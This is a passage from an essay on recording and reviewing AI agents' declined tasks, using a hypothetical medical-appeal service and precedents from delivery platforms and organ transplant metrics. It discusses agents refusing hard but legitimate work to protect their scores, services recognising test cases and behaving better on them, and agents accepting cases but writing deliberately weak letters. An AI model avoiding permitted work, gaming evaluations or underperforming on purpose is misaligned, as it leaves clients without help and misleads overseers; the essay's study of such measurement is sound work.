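The off-label appeal can count against AppealDesk, or against the model it rents, only if somebody wrote down that a client offered the file.

### What a record of offers contains

A usable record needs five entries for every task.

| Entry | In the AppealDesk case | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| The offer | The file, the date, and the service, scaffold and model version that received it | The refusal leaves no trace |
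| The difficulty, judged before the attempt | Hard, with perhaps a one-in-five chance of success | The service can call any file hopeless afterwards |
| The response | The agent declined (it could also have accepted, not replied, or never seen the file because a form screened it out) | Silence and filters don't count as refusals |
| The reason for a refusal | The agent said it could not help with this appeal | Nobody can tell avoidance from a warranted refusal |
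| The outcome | No letter, and later the result of any appeal the client made elsewhere | Nobody learns what the refusal cost |

The client or a marketplace has to make these entries, because an owner who kept the record could leave out the embarrassing ones. AppealDesk's clients come straight to its website, so some outside body would have to collect their offers.

Human work platforms already log offers. *Pricing, bundling, and driver behavior in crowdsourced delivery* (2025) uses data from Meituan, a Chinese food-delivery company. Over eight days, Meituan made 654,343 offers to 4,955 couriers and recorded whether the courier accepted each one. Couriers accepted 89.1% of the offers, and nearly a third never declined any. A yes-or-no record is easy to keep, but it can't show whether a refusal was sensible or lazy.

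Some parts of such a recording system already exist for AI agents. The Agent2Agent protocol, a common format in which agents pass each other tasks, has separate final states for tasks that an agent completed, failed or rejected. According to Google Cloud's *REST Resource*, "rejected" means that the agent decided not to perform the task, either at the start or after finding that it couldn't or wouldn't continue. But this status is a message to whoever sent the task, and nobody has to publish it. According to RNWY, a site that scores registered agents, a marketplace called Olas records every request, delivery and payment on a blockchain. A reader could presumably find requests that no agent fulfilled, but not the reasons.

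Other recent work starts recording too late to capture declined tasks. The evidence record that Chishti and colleagues propose lists the agent, the task, the outcome and how rigorously somebody checked it, so it begins with finished work. In the job market that Chiu and colleagues simulated, only paid jobs and benchmark tests change an agent's reputation. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) sorts 487 cases by whether the agent acted, the AI was the target, a person acted on its output, or a security test produced the behaviour. It has no class for declined work, and because it lists only incidents, it has no count of offers from which to calculate how often agents decline. No proposal from 2025 or 2026 appears to require a marketplace to record declined work along with its difficulty and the reason for declining.

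### Assigning the tasks

One rule is to assign tasks instead of letting the agent choose them. A fixed benchmark gives every model the same tasks and keeps the refused ones in the total. Claude Fable 5 refused all of the hacking challenges that Kassianik and colleagues assigned, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused most of them. Both models also had to answer each of 31 questions about attacks on a fictional company three times by searching its security logs. On this defensive work, Fable 5 refused in 5 of its 93 runs and Sol in none, and they earned 88% and 91% of the points, respectively. Because both models received both sets of tasks, a reader can see that they were avoiding attacks rather than security work in general. If they had chosen their own tasks, they could have skipped the attacks unnoticed.

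Assignment might also work in a market. In *The Design of Centralized Matching Systems on Two-Sided Platforms*, Zhang, Miao and colleagues (2026) studied a Singapore taxi company whose drivers could see each request and decide whether to take it. They modeled how drivers and passengers choose, then simulated a switch to automatic assignment. In the simulation, average driver earnings rose because drivers spent less time empty while waiting for a better trip, and passengers benefited too. But that is an average, and a driver who is too tired for a long trip has a good reason to decline it. Agents also need a way to decline assigned work, since some of it will be harmful or beyond their abilities, and somebody then has to judge their reasons.

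Developers can game a fixed set of tasks by training on it. Chishti and colleagues warn that agents may pass standard tests without real competence, and suggest generating new tasks during testing. A service that can recognise test cases can also treat them better than real ones.

A record keeper could get around this by posing as ordinary clients and sending AppealDesk old appeals whose results it already knows. AppealDesk gets about 20 hard files a year, so adding 20 old ones would double the evidence and cost at most $1,000, at $50 an appeal. If AppealDesk declined one, the record keeper would already know whether it could have won, without waiting a year for an insurer's decision.

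### Publishing acceptance and completion rates

A second rule lets agents decline tasks but shows everybody how often they do. DoorDash's *Dasher Ratings Explained* describes such a system for couriers. The acceptance rate is the share of the last 100 offers that a courier accepted, and letting the timer run out counts as declining. There is no minimum, but DoorDash's *Overall Dasher Rating* says that a higher rate earns points towards priority access to high-paying orders. The completion rate is the share of the last 100 accepted orders that the courier delivered. It must stay at 90% or above, though DoorDash excuses orders that went wrong for reasons outside the courier's control.

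These rules would work badly for agents. If a failed request counts as incomplete, agent A from the earlier comparison, which attempted everything, has a completion rate of 86%. That is below the minimum, so it could lose its account. Agent B, which declined 15 hard requests, has a completion rate of 93% and would lose only some perks for its lower acceptance rate. The rules are tolerable for couriers because few deliveries are too difficult to finish. For agents, a minimum completion rate with no check on acceptance would remove the agent that takes hard cases.

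Penalties for declining may also have little effect. Fatemi Pour, Madnanizdeh and Joshaghani (2023), in *Accept or reject a ride?*, fitted a model to data from Tapsi, an Iranian ride-hailing company. They estimated that making drivers wait ten minutes after a refusal would raise acceptance by 0.07 percentage points. Hiding trip details from drivers would raise it by 1.81 points, or by 4.5 if they had no other way to earn money. A deployer with plenty of easy clients elsewhere would have a similar reason to ignore a penalty. But the study doesn't test what happens when customers can see drivers' acceptance rates and use them to choose, as they would with a reputation.

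Organ transplantation is a closer precedent, because organ offers vary greatly in difficulty. Since July 2023, the US transplant system has compared the number of organ offers each hospital program accepts with the number expected based on similar offers nationwide, according to UNOS's *Pre-implementation notice*. The expected number accounts for the donor, the patient, the distance between them and how far down the list the offer came.

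For agents, the ratio of actual to expected acceptances has to be calculated separately for hard cases. Suppose services typically accept 95% of routine requests and 50% of hard ones. They would then accept 86 of the 100 requests. B accepted 85, so its overall ratio is 0.99, which looks normal. On the hard requests alone, B accepted 5 of an expected 10, a ratio of 0.5.

The transplant rule has two exclusions that an agent's owner would want to copy. First, it ignores organs that no hospital accepted. This is reasonable for kidneys, since some are presumably unusable, but if every appeal service turned away the off-label file, the case would be missing from all their records. Second, the rule ignores offers that skipped a hospital. *Use of Offer Bypass Filters under the Circular Kidney Allocation System* (Yu, King and colleagues, 2024) describes the filters hospitals use to screen out kidneys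 in advance. In January 2021 the median hospital left 66 of 91 filters open.

AppealDesk's intake form could do the same job. Yu and colleagues mention their earlier finding that hospitals with stricter filters did not have higher acceptance ratios, which suggests that hospitals weren't using filters to look good. However, that finding dates from before the ratio became an official measure, when hospitals had less to gain from raising it. HRSA's *New Pre-Transplant Performance Metric Now in Effect, Offer Acceptance Rate Ratio* now lists greater use of filters among the measure's aims. Filters save time when a hospital would certainly refuse, and an agent marketplace would want to save that time too. It could allow filters and still publish how many files each one removed.

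The effect of the transplant measure is still unclear. *Spring 2025 MPSC Metrics Overview* (2025), from OPTN, the US transplant network, reports that 25 of 731 active programs were flagged for low acceptance. In an earlier document, OPTN said that too little time had passed to judge the results. In that document, its committee also changed the threshold for flagging poor survival so that hospitals would worry less about scrutiny and accept more complex organs. The committee evidently thought that an acceptance measure would not be enough while hospitals still feared a bad outcome score.

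A Medicare payment scheme for kidney transplants combines the two kinds of measure. According to Jones Day's *CMS Finalizes the Increasing Organ Transplant Access Model* (2025), a hospital can earn 60 points for the number of transplants, 20 for accepting offers and 20 for how long the kidneys last. A hospital that declines risky kidneys to protect the last 20 points could lose some of the other 80. But it could still reach its transplant target with low-risk kidneys, just as an agent could reach a volume target with routine files.

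### Reviewing refusals

AppealDesk's refusal of a forged medical record lowers its acceptance rate as much as its refusal of the off-label appeal. Under a third rule, an independent reviewer would count unjustified refusals as failures and leave justified ones out of the score.

A marketplace could borrow a procedure from Seattle's law on app-based workers. According to the Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights*, before a company removes a worker, it usually has to investigate, show that a violation more likely than not took place, and hand over the records it relied on. The worker can appeal and should get an answer within 14 days. But the same law forbids companies to remove workers for rejecting offers, however many. That rule protects people who need the income and may have good reasons to decline. An AI service has a weaker claim to that protection,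 though the company behind it may still want to choose its customers.

The main objection to any penalty for declining is that it would push agents into harmful or incompetent work. The evidence for this is strong, since agents in tests already attempt many tasks they should decline. Whether review can resolve the objection depends on how often reviewers are right.

Suppose an agent has refused 100 requests, 70 with good reason and 30 to avoid hard cases, and a reviewer judges each refusal correctly 90% of the time. The reviewer penalizes 27 of the 30 avoidances but also 7 of the 70 warranted refusals, so about one penalty in five is a mistake. A second opinion helps if the reviewers make their errors independently.

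| Method | Avoidances penalized, of 30 | Warranted refusals penalized, of 70 | Reviews needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalize every refusal | 30 | 70 | 0 |
| One reviewer | 27 | 7 | 100 |
| A second reviewer has to confirm each penalty | 24.3 | 0.7 | 134 |
| Two reviewers, and a third if they disagree | 29.2 | 2.0 | 218 |

Having a second reviewer confirm penalties prevents nine-tenths of the wrong penalties. It takes a third more work and misses only a few more cases of avoidance. This seems the best trade-off where a wrong penalty could push an agent towards harm.

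The share of penalties that are mistaken also depends on how many refusals are warranted. If 95 of the 100 were warranted, a single reviewer would catch 4.5 avoidances and wrongly penalize 9.5 proper refusals, so most penalties would be mistakes. A service that receives many dangerous requests therefore needs the second reviewer more than AppealDesk does.

Review also changes which cases are worth attempting. Let s be the agent's current success rate and p its chance of completing the next case. A success raises the score in proportion to 1 − s and a failure lowers it in proportion to s, so an attempt changes the score by p − s on average. Avoiding the case changes it by −0.9s, because one reviewer catches 90% of avoidances. Attempting is better for the score when

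p − s > −0.9s, or p > 0.1s.

Under this rule, at a success rate of 86%, attempting a case would be better for the score than declining it whenever the chance of success is above 8.6%. If the score counted only attempts, that threshold would be 86%. AppealDesk would now do better by attempting the appeal that has a one-in-five chance of success.

A warranted refusal counts against the agent by 0.1s on average, because the reviewer makes mistakes. Attempting the case would be better for its score only if p were above 0.9s, or about 77% when s is 86%. An agent that would probably botch a task therefore still does better by declining, which makes the objection much weaker for incompetent work. But harmful work, such as forging a medical record, may be easy to do, and the client will be pleased with it. To deter it, reviewers have to check accepted work too and count harmful work as a failure.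 With s still at 86%, refusing is better for the agent's score if reviewers catch at least 23% of such jobs.

If a billing specialist charges $30 to read a file, 100 reviews cost $3,000, or $111 for each avoidance caught, which is more than twice what AppealDesk charges for an appeal. The marketplace could instead review a random fifth of refusals and multiply each penalty by five. The average penalty would stay the same and the cost would fall to $600, but an agent would lose five times as much from one wrong verdict.

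The reviewer also needs to see what happened inside the service. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends keeping the inputs and outputs of every component, including filters, with times and identifiers. It suggests including redacted logs in ordinary reports and giving investigators the complete ones. With such logs, a reviewer could see whether the model, the company's prompt or a filter caused the service to refuse the file. For a medical appeal, someone would still have to ask the patient's permission.

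Review creates its own opportunities for cheating. In the forum discussion of the ERC-8183 job standard, a contributor pointed out that one person could use two addresses to act as both provider and evaluator of a job, collect the payment and deliver nothing. An owner who controlled the reviewer could likewise excuse every refusal. Another contributor proposed settling disputes by a majority of three reviewers, and Chishti and colleagues suggest assigning reviewers at random and tracking each one's reliability. Three reviewers that run on the same model would tend to share its mistakes, so their agreement would be weaker evidence than assumed in the table.

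A rival could also attack an agent by sending it requests that it ought to refuse. With one reviewer, 100 requests for forged records would produce about ten wrong penalties. A small fee for each offer would make the attack expensive. An agent could try to avoid a penalty by giving a persuasive reason, so the reviewer should judge the file before reading the agent's explanation.

### Poor work on accepted cases

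If the rules penalize only refusals, AppealDesk can accept every hard file and write weak letters. A lost appeal and an unjustified refusal both count as failures, but AppealDesk keeps the $50 fee when it writes a letter. The client is worse off than after an honest refusal, because they have paid for the letter and lost time they could have spent finding better help. Acceptance rates don't measure this harm, and they would make AppealDesk appear to be improving.

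Counting how much work an agent did won't reliably expose weak effort, because a skilled agent may finish quickly while a confused one keeps going. On the defensive security questions, Fable 5 used its tools 309 times and earned 88% of the points. DeepSeek v4 Flash had a larger budget and used its tools 4,938 times, but earned 74%.

A better check is to list what the work must contain before the agent starts. For the off-label file, the list would include the policy's exclusion, and a letter that never mentioned it would count as an unjustified refusal even if the rest were excellent. Reviewers could check a sample of accepted hard cases this way. This would catch an agent that answered an easier question, but not one that mentioned the exclusion and argued poorly about it. To catch poor arguments, the marketplace would have to compare the agent's results on hard cases with other agents',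 which it couldn't do until the insurers had decided.

Partial answers need their own category. Kashif and colleagues found that 36 of the 297 responses that passed the refusal filter in one set of prompts began with a disclaimer about being an AI and then gave an answer. They recommend recording these separately rather than counting them as refusals or compliance. An appeal letter that covers two of an insurer's three objections would also belong in this category, and the client could decide whether it was worth having.

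### One record for all of a developer's versions

The fourth rule keeps every version's results on the developer's record, even after the developer retires that version. Transplant measures already work this way to some extent, because they score the hospital's program, which remains when a surgeon leaves.

If the record dropped retired models, a developer could raise its average by retiring a low scorer. In OpenAI's results on the hacking challenges, GPT-5.5 and the three GPT-5.6 models averaged 62% with refusals counted as failures. Dropping Sol, by far the lowest scorer, would raise the average to 80% without any model getting better. This is only an illustration, since many of Sol's refusals may have been warranted and a reviewer should remove those first.

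Developers should still be able to recover from old mistakes. Their record could give each case less weight as it ages, whether or not the version that handled it is still on sale. Retiring a bad version early would then not improve the record, but releasing a better one would as new cases came in. Customers choosing a model would still need a separate record for each version, because the developer's average is a poor guide to any one of them.

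A developer could hide its results on hard cases by releasing a cheap model that handles millions of easy ones, so hard cases need their own pooled score. It could also sell its worst models through a company with another name. Gatta and colleagues point out that one owner may run several agents at once if identities are easy to obtain. The record would also miss private variants, which have no clients and so receive no offers, unless testers such as Arena submitted their results.

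The record keeper can pool results only if it knows which developer is behind each agent. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposed identifiers that link an action to the agent, its user, its developer and its deployer. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) describes giving each instance an identifier that can carry links to the instance that created it and to past incidents. It compares this identifier to an aircraft's tail number, which can lead to maintenance records for the plane's parts. With such an identifier, the client's complaint about AppealDesk's Monday copy could reach the developer's record even though the copy had shut down.

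*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that clients and other agents could require an identifier before dealing with an agent, which would give deployers a reason to adopt one. It also warns that people can steal identifiers, or use them to target particular agents and their users. A thief could add refusals to another company's record. Anyone can also download an open-weight model, change the weights and run the result under the original name. Cases handled under that name belong on the developer's record only if somebody can confirm that the weights are the ones the developer released.
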